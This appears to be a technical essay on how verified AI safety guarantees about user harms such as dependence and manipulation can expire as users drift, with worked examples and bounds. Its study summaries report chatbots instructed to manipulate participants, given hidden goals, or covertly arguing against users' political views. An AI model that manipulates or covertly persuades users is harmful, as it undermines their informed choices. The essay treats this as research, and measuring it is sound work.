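# Monitoring and re-verifying AI safety guarantees when the deployed system changes its users

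## Why a guarantee about users can expire

An AI safety guarantee is a verified bound on the probability that a system will cause a stated harm. Engineers have produced such guarantees for aircraft controllers and robots, whose surroundings follow well-understood physical laws. Researchers now want to extend them to systems that talk with people, where the harm may be manipulation or dependence on the system. These guarantees rely on a mathematical description of how people respond to the system, but months of use can change people so that they respond differently. The guarantee may then fail even if the proof is correct and the developer has changed nothing. Monitoring checks during deployment whether the description still fits the users, and re-verification computes the guarantee again with an updated description.

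### Requirements on effects

Many rules for chatbots concern outputs. For example, a developer can forbid an assistant from writing that it will be lonely if the user logs off, and can check compliance by reading transcripts. An effect-based specification limits the system's effects on people's beliefs, choices or dependence on it. An example is "At most 5% of users become dependent within 30 sessions." Transcripts alone cannot show whether a system meets this specification.

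European law already contains something similar. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which bans systems that influence people subliminally, or deliberately manipulate or deceive them, with the aim or effect of materially distorting their behavior. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(a) sets conditions on the technique and on its aim or effect, but it doesn't set a probability, which a guarantee needs.

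Monitoring a model's outputs for manipulation is a poor substitute for measuring how they affect users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, investments or nutritional supplements with the model Gemini 3 Pro, while a control group read cards. The researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques with some participants, and gave it a hidden goal but no such instruction with others. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one manipulative technique, such as an appeal to fear, when it was explicitly instructed to manipulate, against 8.8% when it was not. Both versions changed beliefs more often than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly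 from each other. Appeals to fear or guilt were even associated with less belief change. In the investment task, however, the explicit instruction did strengthen beliefs more. The conversations were also short and the stakes small, so the findings may not carry over to months of companionship.

### The human model as an assumption of the proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds a guarantee from a specification of acceptable effects, a world model and a verifier. The world model describes how the system affects its surroundings. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification within that model, or bounds the probability that it does. The paper points out that without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs, not the outcomes. For a specification about effects, the user is the most important part of the world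 to model. The human model is the mathematical description of how users respond to the system. It covers a modelled population, which consists of the users, their proportions and their states. A user state is any feature that affects a person's response, such as trust or attachment.

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives a small example of why the proof needs an assumption about user behaviour. A child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food, and the chatbot recommends taking a bowl. This advice becomes dangerous if the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave. In the paper's framework, a person has an internal state that changes with the system's actions, the person's own actions and what the person observes elsewhere. The designer sets a bound on what the person might do in each situation. If a safety monitor approves the starting point, the theorem guarantees that the interaction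 will avoid every state the system classes as a failure, for any human behaviour inside the bound. The theorem does not cover behaviour outside the bound. Likewise, any guarantee that harm will stay below some level depends on users responding as assumed. The paper offers its guarantee as a roadmap, since engineers had until then built such safety filters only for physical machines.

A designer could widen the bound to cover everything a person might do, and the guarantee would then survive any change in the users, but the system would be less useful. Bajcsy and Fisac report that pessimistic bounds have often made automated systems overly cautious even in ordinary encounters. In the extreme case for a companion assistant, if the bound assumes that any user might become dependent after any message, only an assistant that never replies can pass. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can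 build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and interpretable, and suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and proving the result for each. The proof then applies only as long as real users stay inside the set.

To the objection that the world is too complex to model, the same authors reply that every argument for safety relies on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit so that people can check them. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) asks for assumptions that the system can monitor efficiently while it runs, and concedes that this may force the designer to accept a stronger assumption than the proof would otherwise need. Stronger assumptions are also easier to violate. Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025), in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, go further and expect that operating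 the system will invalidate assumptions made at design time, including those about how people interact with the technology.

### A companion assistant

Consider an example, with invented numbers, of an assistant that people use for company. The human model divides users into those who are dependent on the assistant and those who are not. At verification, a user who is not dependent has a 0.1% chance of becoming so in each session. The chance of staying non-dependent through 30 sessions is 0.999³⁰, or 97.04%, so the chance of becoming dependent within those sessions is 2.96%. The guarantee allows 5%, which leaves a margin of 2.04 percentage points.

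The 0.1% figure is the calculation's entire model of users, and the rest is arithmetic. Using one fixed figure means assuming, which is easy to overlook, that a user's chance of becoming dependent is the same in her first session and her three-hundredth, regardless of exposure (how much she has used the system). Under this assumption, a user who reaches session 300 without becoming dependent still faces a 2.96% chance over the next 30 sessions. If her chance per session has meanwhile doubled to 0.2%, the true figure is 5.83%, and the bound no longer holds for her.

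### Three ways the population changes

The doubling just described is a change in the same people. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) calls this an individual feedback loop, in which a system's decision alters the characteristics of the person it concerns, as when recommended news articles shift a reader's opinion. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) writes it as an equation in which a user's next state depends on her present state and on what the system has just shown her. Such loops also occur off screen. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. If human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them, the safety record no longer supports the conclusion that people drew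 from it. For conversational systems, how fast such changes happen has to be measured.

The population can also change when no individual does, because some users leave and others stay. Suppose the 0.1% is an average, with 80% of users running a risk of 0.05% per session and 20% running 0.3%. Over 30 sessions this mixture gives an average risk of 2.92%, almost the verified figure. If three quarters of the low-risk users get bored and leave, and all the high-risk users stay, the two groups become equal in size and the average rises to 5.05%. The guarantee then fails even though no individual is more vulnerable than before. If the 5% limit had applied to each user separately, the guarantee would have been false from the first day, since a high-risk user's risk over 30 sessions is 8.62%. Departures can therefore break a guarantee about the average user, but not one about every user.

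Pagan and colleagues call this a sampling feedback loop. Their example is speech recognition that works badly for non-native speakers, who stop using it. The developer may not notice, because only the remaining users still supply data. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024) reviews formal models of this process, some of which track whether a viewer has left the platform. Her decision to leave may depend on the quality of earlier recommendations. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) models the population as a mixture of fixed groups whose shares change depending on how accurately a predictor serves each group.

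Finally, users also change for reasons unrelated to the system. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the ageing of a hospital's patients as an example of a shift that no predictive model caused. Similarly, a wave of layoffs could leave more of the companion assistant's users alone at home. Outside drift is change of this kind, which would have happened without the system. Induced drift is change that the deployed system causes, either by altering its users or by influencing which of them stay. Both can void a guarantee, but only induced drift can be expected to respond when the developer alters the product.

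The data can change without any of these happening. Pagan and colleagues note that the time a person spends looking at an item depends on what the recommender has offered, whether or not her interests have changed. Similarly, longer sessions with a companion assistant might mean that the user is growing attached to it, or only that its replies are longer.

### The distribution map

Machine learning has a notation for induced drift. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) studied predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a bank that judges an applicant risky charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In their paper, *Performative Prediction*, θ denotes the parameters of the deployed model, and D(θ) denotes the distribution of people and outcomes that results from deploying it. The distribution map is the function that takes each θ to its D(θ). For a guarantee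 about users, θ can stand for any setting of the system, including its memory features or how often it sends reminders, and D(θ) for the user population that this setting produces.

Let h(θ, D) be the probability of harm when a system with setting θ serves population D. Let D₀ be the population at verification, and D(θ) the population that results from deploying the system. Verification usually comes before deployment, so the verifier has shown that h(θ, D₀) is at most 5%, but users need h(θ, D(θ)) to be at most 5%. These are the same statement only if deployment leaves the population unchanged. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) identifies the corresponding difficulty for prediction, where parameters that are optimal for the initial distribution are most likely no longer optimal for the one they induce. Because the first deployment can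 change the population, the guarantee may stop applying even if the developer never updates the system.

In the original theory the same setting always induces the same distribution, however long it has been in use. This suits a population that reacts once and then stays put. Perdomo and colleagues also proved conditions under which repeated retraining settles, a result that bears on re-verification. But attachment builds up over many sessions, and a theory without memory cannot represent that. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the next population depend on the current one as well as on the deployed model, so that repeated use of an unchanged model can go on shifting the population. In one of their examples the new population is a mixture:

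Dₜ = (1 − δ)Dₜ₋₁ + δD(θ)

Here δ is the share of the remaining distance that the population covers in each period. For the companion assistant, we can suppose that under D(θ) users who are not yet dependent have a 0.2% chance per session of becoming dependent, instead of 0.1%, and that δ is 0.1 per week. If each user's chance stays fixed over the 30 sessions in question, the average probability of becoming dependent begins at 2.96% and rises to 4.93% after 11 weeks and 5.02% after 12. The guarantee was correct when the verifier issued it and for 11 weeks afterward, but it no longer held at week 12, even though the software had not changed.

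Outside drift needs a further term. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the population at time t as

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ

where Pₜ is a distribution that the system does not affect and αₜ, between 0 and 1, is its weight. With αₜ at 0 all change comes from the system, and with αₜ at 1 none does. The formula is convenient, but it keeps the two influences apart. A layoff that makes a user lonely, and so makes the assistant more habit-forming for her, belongs to neither term alone.

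A better human model could include the drift in advance. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification, and they advise assuming that powerful AI will create unfamiliar conditions. In the example, the developer could replace the constant 0.1% with a chance that rises with exposure, and verify the assistant against that. The guarantee would then still hold if users drifted at the expected pace, but the proof would depend on how steeply the chance rises. The developer would have to estimate this at launch, before anyone has used the assistant for a year.

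## How fast sustained use changes people

The steepness of that rise is a drift rate, the amount by which users change per unit of exposure. In the companion example, it is how much each further session raises a user's chance of becoming dependent. The obvious source for such a figure is longitudinal studies, in which researchers question the same people more than once. Several now exist for chatbot users. Most report average scores for attachment, loneliness or opinion, and their results differ on whether a few weeks of use changes people much.

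### A month with relationship-seeking models

The most detailed measurements of attachment come from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk with the model Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied the model's warmth with a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to its internal activations. The vector's strength, λ, ran from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (warm, with simulated emotion and claims of lived experience). They randomly assigned each participant one of five strengths. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

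Every Friday, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. This score, which the researchers call separation distress, rose by 1.92 points a week. It rose faster with warmer models, by an extra 0.61 points a week for each unit increase in λ.

Neither number can go directly into a human model. At 1.92 points a week, a user would move across the entire scale in a year (1.92 × 52 = 99.8), which is implausible. The increase came mainly from the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may reflect the end of the study more than accumulated use. It also combines all versions of the AI model, and there was no group without AI for comparison. Random assignment supports causal conclusions only about the difference between versions, and that difference, 0.61, barely reached statistical significance.

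Averaged over the month, people with relationship-seeking versions scored 6.04 points higher on separation distress than people with relationship-avoiding ones. The gap grew by only about a point a week, too slowly to reach that size between the first Friday and the fourth, so most of it probably existed by the end of the first week. This suggests that the change was quick at first and then slow. A straight line through the four Fridays would miss the early part.

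Other user states changed at different speeds, and some changed in the opposite direction. Participants' sense that the model understood them fell by 1.70 points a week. In the first session, they rated relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Their view of the model as a tool or a friend settled within a week. A human model that tracks several user states therefore needs a separate rate of change for each.

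Kirk and colleagues also looked for behavioral signs of attachment. At the end of the study, participants could give up some of their time to say goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as in a separate study of 1,506 people who had talked to the model only once, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies.

The most relevant result for a guarantee is the number of people whose separation distress rose while their liking for the model fell. The researchers treat this pattern as a sign of dependency forming, and they found it in 23.0% of participants. Relationship-seeking versions of the model produced one additional person with this pattern for every 23 users, compared with relationship-avoiding versions. When the conversations were also personal, the figure was one in 11, or about 9 percentage points.

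Those 9 points are not comparable to the 5% limit in the companion example, because the pattern describes the direction of two trends over a month, and a user can fit it without being dependent in any ordinary sense. The month of relationship-seeking AI also had no discernible effect on participants' emotional or social health. Dropout is less of a worry here than in most of this research, since 91.2% of those who began the conversations finished the study.

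### Minutes of use and topics of conversation

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, but the heaviest user averaged 27.65.

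People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month more dependent on it, lonelier and less sociable, after adjustment for their starting scores. The regression coefficient was 0.10 for dependence and 0.03 for loneliness. Participants chose how long to talk, and a person who is becoming dependent will probably talk for longer, so the coefficients mix the effect of use on dependence with the effect of dependence on use. A human model needs the effect of use alone, as a rate per unit of exposure.

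The features that the researchers did assign at random had small and sometimes surprising effects. Users of the engaging voice scored 0.11 lower on dependence than text users, at equal time spent. But the engaging voice led people to talk for longer (6.16 minutes a day against 4.35), and the equal-time comparison leaves out any harm from the extra minutes.

Two gaps in the design limit what the trial can show about speed. Across all conditions, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. The researchers also didn't measure dependence until after a week of use, when it averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. If dependence changes fastest at the start, as separation distress seems to have done in the British experiment, the trial missed the fastest change.

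*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger change in the same participants, who were asked whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. After 28 days of personal conversations, the preference for humans had fallen by 10.3% and the preference for AI had risen by 11.6%. The changes were 5.4% and 9.5% with freely chosen topics, and there was hardly any change with non-personal topics. Because the topic conditions were assigned at random, a seasonal trend cannot explain the contrast. These are stated preferences, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, and people may not act on them. The finding implies that the drift rate in a human model depends on what people talk about, which the users of a deployed product decide for themselves.

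### Trials that found little or no change

In 2024, Chandra and colleagues ran a five-week experiment with 149 people. They asked 89 of them to spend at least ten minutes a day talking to a chatbot about social and emotional matters, such as personal struggles or stress, while the other 60 used AI and the internet as usual. The first group grew more attached to the chatbot and found it more empathetic. Self-reported dependency did not measurably increase in either group.

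In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) questioned 114 of the same people a year later and found no significant remaining difference between the groups in dependence, problematic use, loneliness or attitudes to AI. Problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of life, averaged 1.62 on a 1-to-5 scale. Only seven people (6.1%) scored above the midpoint. If five weeks of emotional conversation normally started a self-reinforcing increase in dependence, some sign of it should have been visible by then.

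The follow-up is weaker evidence about longer use. Both groups could use AI as they liked during the intervening year, so the comparison tests whether the five weeks had lasting effects, not the effects of a year of daily use. Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only once, so their data cannot show how fast it changed. With 114 people, the 95% confidence interval around 6.1% runs from about 3% to 12%, so if harm were defined by the scale's midpoint, the data could not show whether a 5% limit had been met. The people who did not return were also younger and more impulsive, and 74% of them had reported a mental-health condition at the start, compared with 47% of those who stayed.

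In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) included the comparison group that the ChatGPT trial lacked. They assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a companion app, or play word games for ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or effects on their relationships. The chatbot users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. More vulnerable participants reported no greater social effects than the others.

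Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the chatbot group said they had continued using the app, compared with 62% of the other group who had kept playing the games. This is evidence against the idea that companion chatbots are habit-forming for almost anyone who tries them. However, the participants were paid recruits who had not sought out a companion, and only six people reported still using Replika. The trial was also small, with groups of 78 and 77 people. By a standard power calculation, a trial of that size would detect a difference of 0.45 standard deviations about 80% of the time and would usually miss a smaller one.

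Another null result, on opinions, comes from a much larger study, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

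This finding is the most directly relevant to a guarantee against manipulation, and it is reassuring. The covert effect averages about 0.004 standard deviations a week over the eight weeks. But that rate depends on how often the policy came up and how far each exchange moved people. If a developer made the product raise political subjects more often, the weekly figure would no longer apply, even if users were just as hard to persuade as before. It would therefore be better to base a human model on the number of relevant conversations than on the number of weeks.

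Changes in opinion also fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of one conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. How quickly repeated conversations add up depends on what happens to the remainder. Suppose a user has one persuasive conversation a month for a year, each with the same immediate effect, and 40% of that effect is left after a month. If every effect keeps shrinking by the same proportion each month, the total after the twelfth conversation is 1.67 times the immediate effect of one. If the remaining 40% is permanent, the total is 5.4 times (1 + 11 × 0.4). A human model that ignored fading would give 12 times. One follow-up is enough to rule out the 12-fold figure, but not to tell which of the other two is right.

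### A year of Character.AI use

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Americans who had chosen to use Character.AI, a platform for talking with invented characters. They surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 362.5 days, by which time 108 of the 439 had stopped using it.

People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start also did so a year later, with a standardised coefficient of 0.43. They also used them more for companionship (0.32) and disclosed more about themselves (0.28) a year later. These coefficients don't measure growth. The 0.43 means that heavy users tended to remain heavy users relative to the rest, which can happen while everyone's use rises, falls or stays level. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots a year later, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217,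 which is a direct sign of change. This net increase doesn't show how many people moved in each direction.

Zhang and colleagues also link sustained use to lower well-being, mainly through less time spent with other people. The researchers did not assign chatbot use at random, and the follow-up survey measured use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so the link may exist because unhappy or isolated people kept talking to chatbots. The platform may also have changed during the year, and the researchers had no access to its update records.

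In the survey, people who used the chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them a year later (odds ratio 1.95). A guarantee about the average user would then apply to a population with a growing share of heavy users.

How quickly people leave is much less certain, because 62.9% of the original sample did not answer the second survey. Of those who did, 24.6% had stopped. The figure for the whole sample would be 9% if none of the missing people had stopped and 72% if all of them had. Most of the missing people had left Prolific, the recruitment site, possibly for reasons unrelated to chatbots. But heavier users were less likely to return, and data on them matter most for a safety guarantee. The researchers adjusted for such differences statistically, but this cannot recover the missing answers.

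### From measured change to a drift rate

A guarantee like the one in the companion example limits the share of users who cross a line, and an average score does not reveal that share. An average rise of 1.92 points could mean that every user moved by 1.92 points and perhaps nobody crossed the line, or that 5% of users moved by 38.4 points and the rest stayed where they were. The guarantee might hold for months in the first case and fail within a week in the second. Researchers would have to publish the whole distribution of individual changes, or at least its upper end, to show which case occurred.

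They would also have to decide what counts as dependence. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. A quarter of them (74 people) agreed that they were dependent on AI, but as a group they did not score as dependent on the existing scales. Those scales borrow heavily from addiction research, whereas the participants had in mind constant use and habitually handing tasks to the chatbot. Depending on the definition, the same population could be far above a 5% limit or well below it.

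Behavioural measures avoid some of the problems of self-report, but they can be hard to interpret. Saying goodbye to a chatbot may be a sign of attachment or of good manners. Continued use after a trial may show a habit, or only that the product is useful. In the British experiment, people who said goodbye reported much more separation distress than people who did not (65.6 against 35.9), so the two kinds of measure were at least consistent there. A more convincing measure for a specification about dependence might be whether people who try to cut down succeed. Suh and colleagues left the question about failed attempts out of their scale of problematic use because their separate dependence scale already covered loss of control.

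Suppose researchers did agree on a threshold for dependence. Counting the people who crossed it would take a large but feasible trial. If the chance of becoming dependent were 0.1% per session, about 40 of 2,000 people would become dependent over 20 sessions. If the chance then doubled, nearly 80 more would do so over the next 20. A trial as large as that of Kirk and colleagues, run for two months instead of one, could detect the doubling that undermined the companion guarantee. Guingrich and Graziano's Replika group had 78 people and 21 sessions, so at 0.1% per session the expected number of dependent users is only 1.6. A trial of that size could rule out a very high rate but is too small to measure a low one.

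The count would still depend on who took part. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 people who already had AI companions to talk to a new, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, they had begun to see it more as they saw their own companions. Experience with one product evidently carries over to another. A developer who counts exposure from a customer's first session will treat an experienced companion user as a beginner, and a rate measured on real beginners may not apply to that user.

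The system can also change with exposure. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) point out in *The User-In-Context Framework* that a chatbot with memory adapts to its user, so by the 500th interaction the user is responding to a meaningfully different chatbot than at the 10th. If so, a measured drift rate describes the user and chatbot together and cannot be treated as the rate at which a fixed system changes a person. There is little evidence for this. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model with memory and found that it made little difference to most outcomes, but their trial ended after about 20 conversations.

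The tested systems also differ from the ones now in use. The trials used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both from 2024. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model corresponded to a λ of 0.28, and attachment in their experiment peaked at a λ of around 0.5. A rate measured with an older, less warm model could therefore be too low for a newer one, although models that became much warmer still might put people off.

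The largest gap in the evidence is on long-term use. At one session a day, a user reaches her 300th session after ten months. The longest experiment lasted eight weeks, and the surveys that cover a year have at most a few measurements, months apart. Two measurements could fit a steady rise, an early jump followed by a plateau, or a rise that has already reversed. Nearly half of the Character.AI users had been on the platform for more than a year when they were first surveyed, but nobody had measured them when they began. Beyond a year, there are no repeated measurements from which to estimate a rate of change.

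The studies can still constrain a human model. They make it implausible that most people become dependent within a month of light use, and give reason to let the drift rate vary with the topic, the AI model's warmth and the user's history. For the most affected users, and for anyone after the first year, the developer has to assume an upper limit on the drift rate, and how long the guarantee holds will depend on that limit.

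## How long a guarantee stays valid

The validity window is the time, or the amount of exposure, before drift could use up the margin and the guarantee could fail. To calculate it, a developer needs to assume an upper limit on the drift rate and know how much harm a given amount of drift can add.

### Small errors over many sessions

Total variation distance can measure drift for any human model. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose the human model gives a user a 0.1% chance of becoming dependent in a session, while the real chance is 0.15%. If the only alternative is that she stays non-dependent, the distance between model and reality is 0.0005. Let ε be an upper bound on this distance across all sessions and user states.

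Over n sessions, the real probability of any event then differs from the modelled probability by at most

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

which is never more than nε. Abate, Redig and Tkachev (2013), in *On the Effect of Perturbation of Conditional Probabilities in Total Variation*, proved this by coupling, a technique that links two random processes so that they agree as often as possible. Imagine a simulated user who follows the human model and a real user who starts in the same state. The distributions of their next responses overlap by at least 1 − ε, so we can link the random draws in such a way that both respond identically with at least that probability. If they do, they enter the next session with the same history, and the same reasoning applies again. After n sessions they are still together with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. An event can happen to one of them and not to the other only if they have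 separated, so its two probabilities cannot differ by more than the chance of separation.

The paper's formula, 2 − 2∏(1 − cₖ/2), looks different because its norm is twice the distance used here. Each cₖ limits the distance in that norm at step k, so setting every cₖ to 2ε and halving the result gives the expression above. Since cₖ can vary from step to step, the theorem also covers users who drift during the n sessions, even if their responses depend on everything that has happened to them so far. The product also includes a factor for the starting population, so an error in the initial mix of users reduces the margin before anyone has drifted.

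*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the same (1 − ε)ⁿ decay by tracking the overlap directly. It explains that nε is too pessimistic over long periods because it counts a new error of ε at every step, even for users who have already separated from the model. With ε at 0.0007, the two formulas almost agree over 30 sessions. Over 3,000 sessions, nε gives 210%, which is impossible for a probability, while the product formula gives 88%.

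The product formula is the tightest possible bound without further information about the users. Abate and his co-authors give a two-state example in which the bound is exact. In the model, a user never changes state, but in reality she switches with probability ε at each step.

Some specifications limit how long a harm lasts rather than whether it occurs. For example, a guarantee might limit the average number of sessions out of 30 in which a user is dependent. Lobel and Parr also bound such totals. An ε of 0.0007 can add at most 0.3 sessions to the average.

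### The window for the companion assistant

Let m be the margin. The guarantee holds as long as 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ is at most m, so the largest tolerable ε is 1 − (1 − m)^(1/n). If ε grows by at most r per week, the validity window in weeks is

T = [1 − (1 − m)^(1/n)] / r

or roughly m/(nr). In the companion example, the margin is 2.04 percentage points over 30 sessions, so the largest tolerable ε is about 0.00069. Suppose that a user's chance of becoming dependent, initially 0.001 per session, rises by 0.00005 with each week of use. The window is then 13.8 weeks.

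This example is simple enough to calculate exactly. The 30-session risk reaches the 5% limit after 14.2 weeks, when the chance per session reaches 0.00171. The general bound gives a slightly shorter window because it adds the whole effect of drift to the original risk, even though some users who become dependent because of drift would have become dependent anyway.

Both figures are based on a constant chance during the 30 sessions. For someone who uses the assistant once a day, 30 sessions take more than four weeks, and her chance keeps rising throughout. Applying the theorem with a different ε for each session shows that the bound covers only 30-session periods that begin by week 11.7.

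Details that are easy to overlook can shorten the window considerably. If the starting mix of users is also wrong by one percentage point, the bound gives 7.1 weeks instead of 13.8. If the guarantee covers 300 sessions with the same margin, it tolerates only a tenth as much drift, and the window shrinks to 1.4 weeks, although someone who uses the system once a day would need 43 weeks to complete 300 sessions.

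A guarantee based on the average drift rate can also fail to protect the users most at risk. Suppose a tenth of users drift five times as fast as the rest, while the average rise stays at 0.00005 per week. The rise is then 0.00018 per week for the fast group and 0.000036 for everyone else. The window is about 4 weeks for the fast group and more than 19 for the others. A guarantee about the average user would last about 14 weeks, but by then a member of the fast group would have a 10% chance of becoming dependent over the next 30 sessions. A guarantee that applies to each user therefore needs a limit on the fastest drift rate.

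### Sharper bounds for a particular model

The general bound covers every possible event, so it can greatly overstate the risk of a particular harm. In the earlier example of low-risk and high-risk users, departures reduce the low-risk share from 80% to 50%. This is a total variation distance of 0.3, so the general bound allows the harm probability to rise by as much as 30 percentage points. The actual rise is 2.1 points, which is 30% of the 7.13-point difference between the two groups' risks over 30 sessions. With a margin of 2.08 points, the mix can shift by 29 percentage points before the guarantee fails, but a developer who relied on the general bound would have declared the guarantee expired after a shift of about two points.

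The 7.13 points are an example of a condition number, which measures how much a result changes per unit of change in an input. In *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems*, Su and Rosenblum (2013) introduced condition numbers to probabilistic model checking, in which software computes the probability that a random process reaches a given state. Their method returns this probability, p, and a condition number, κ. If the true inputs are a small distance Δ from the assumed ones, the true probability should lie within p ± κΔ.

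In one of their tests, a frog hops at random between four rocks, and the probability that it reaches the fourth without landing on the third is 0.5. They then altered the probabilities of its jumps from the first rock in six ways, each the same distance from the original. The method predicted that the result would change by at most 0.00125. Two of the alterations changed it by exactly that amount, three by about half as much and one not at all. The same amount of drift can therefore have very different effects on the harm that a guarantee concerns, depending on which responses change.

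A condition number is reliable only for small changes because it approximates a curve with a straight line. In a second test, on a protocol for assigning network addresses, the actual change slightly exceeded the predicted limit at a distance of 0.006 (0.000048 against 0.000047). Su and Rosenblum conclude that their bounds are adequate but not rigorous. For the companion assistant, the straight line gives a window of 14.0 weeks, slightly shorter than the exact 14.2. This errs on the safe side because the risk curve flattens as the chance per session rises. In another human model, the curve could steepen instead, which would make the estimated window too long.

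Condition numbers also help a developer decide what to measure. A detailed human model might contain thousands of probabilities, most of which hardly affect the harm in question. *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (Badings, Junges and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for computing how strongly a verified result responds to each uncertain probability. The method can find the most influential probabilities without examining them all, and it works on models with more than a million states. A developer could then focus monitoring mostly on the few user responses that this analysis identifies.

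### A larger margin

The most direct way to lengthen the window is to start further from the limit. If the developer makes the assistant less habit-forming, so that the initial chance per session is 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the harm probability at verification falls to 1.49% and the window grows from 13.8 to 23.8 weeks. To achieve this, the developer may have to give up the assistant's warmer personality or the reminders that bring users back.

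Even an assistant with no risk at launch would reach the 5% limit after 34 weeks if the chance rose by 0.00005 per week. No margin under the limit can cover a year of such drift, so the developer would have to slow the drift itself.

Raising the limit to 10% extends the exact window to 50 weeks, but the guarantee then allows twice as many users to become dependent.

### A worst-case set of human models

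The developer can verify the assistant against a set of human models instead of verifying it against one and reserving a margin for error. The standard tool is the robust Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions in which each probability may take any value in a specified set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) explains how verification works. The software calculates backwards from the outcome. In each state, it selects the permitted probabilities that lead to the worst result, then uses that result to evaluate the preceding states. If the set limits the total variation distance from a central model, the worst choice moves as much probability as the limit allows to the most harmful response. For the companion assistant, this calculation reproduces the exact figure of 14.2 weeks.

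The guarantee still holds when users move from one model in the set to another, in any pattern, as long as they remain inside the set and the set is rectangular. A set is rectangular if the probabilities in one state can vary independently of those in any other. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains that for such a set, the worst case with changing probabilities is no worse than the worst case with fixed ones. *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (2017) contains a similar proof for the probability of ever reaching a given state, such as dependence, when each transition probability has its own interval.

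Without rectangularity this can fail. Grand-Clément gives the example of a process that moves between two states and yields a reward whenever it stays in place. The set contains a model that always sends the process to the first state, a model that always sends it to the second, and every mixture of the two. Under any fixed mixture, the process stays in place at least half the time in the long run. If the mixture can change at every step, the process can move every time and yield no reward.

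A developer could run into this problem while trying to make the set less pessimistic. Suppose data suggest that people who become attached quickly also lose interest quickly. Linking the two probabilities removes some implausible users from the set, but it also makes the set non-rectangular. A user who drifted from one permitted pattern to another could then do worse than any fixed user the developer had checked. Non-rectangular sets are also much harder to compute with, as Suilen and colleagues report. Using the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one avoids both problems but brings back the implausible users.

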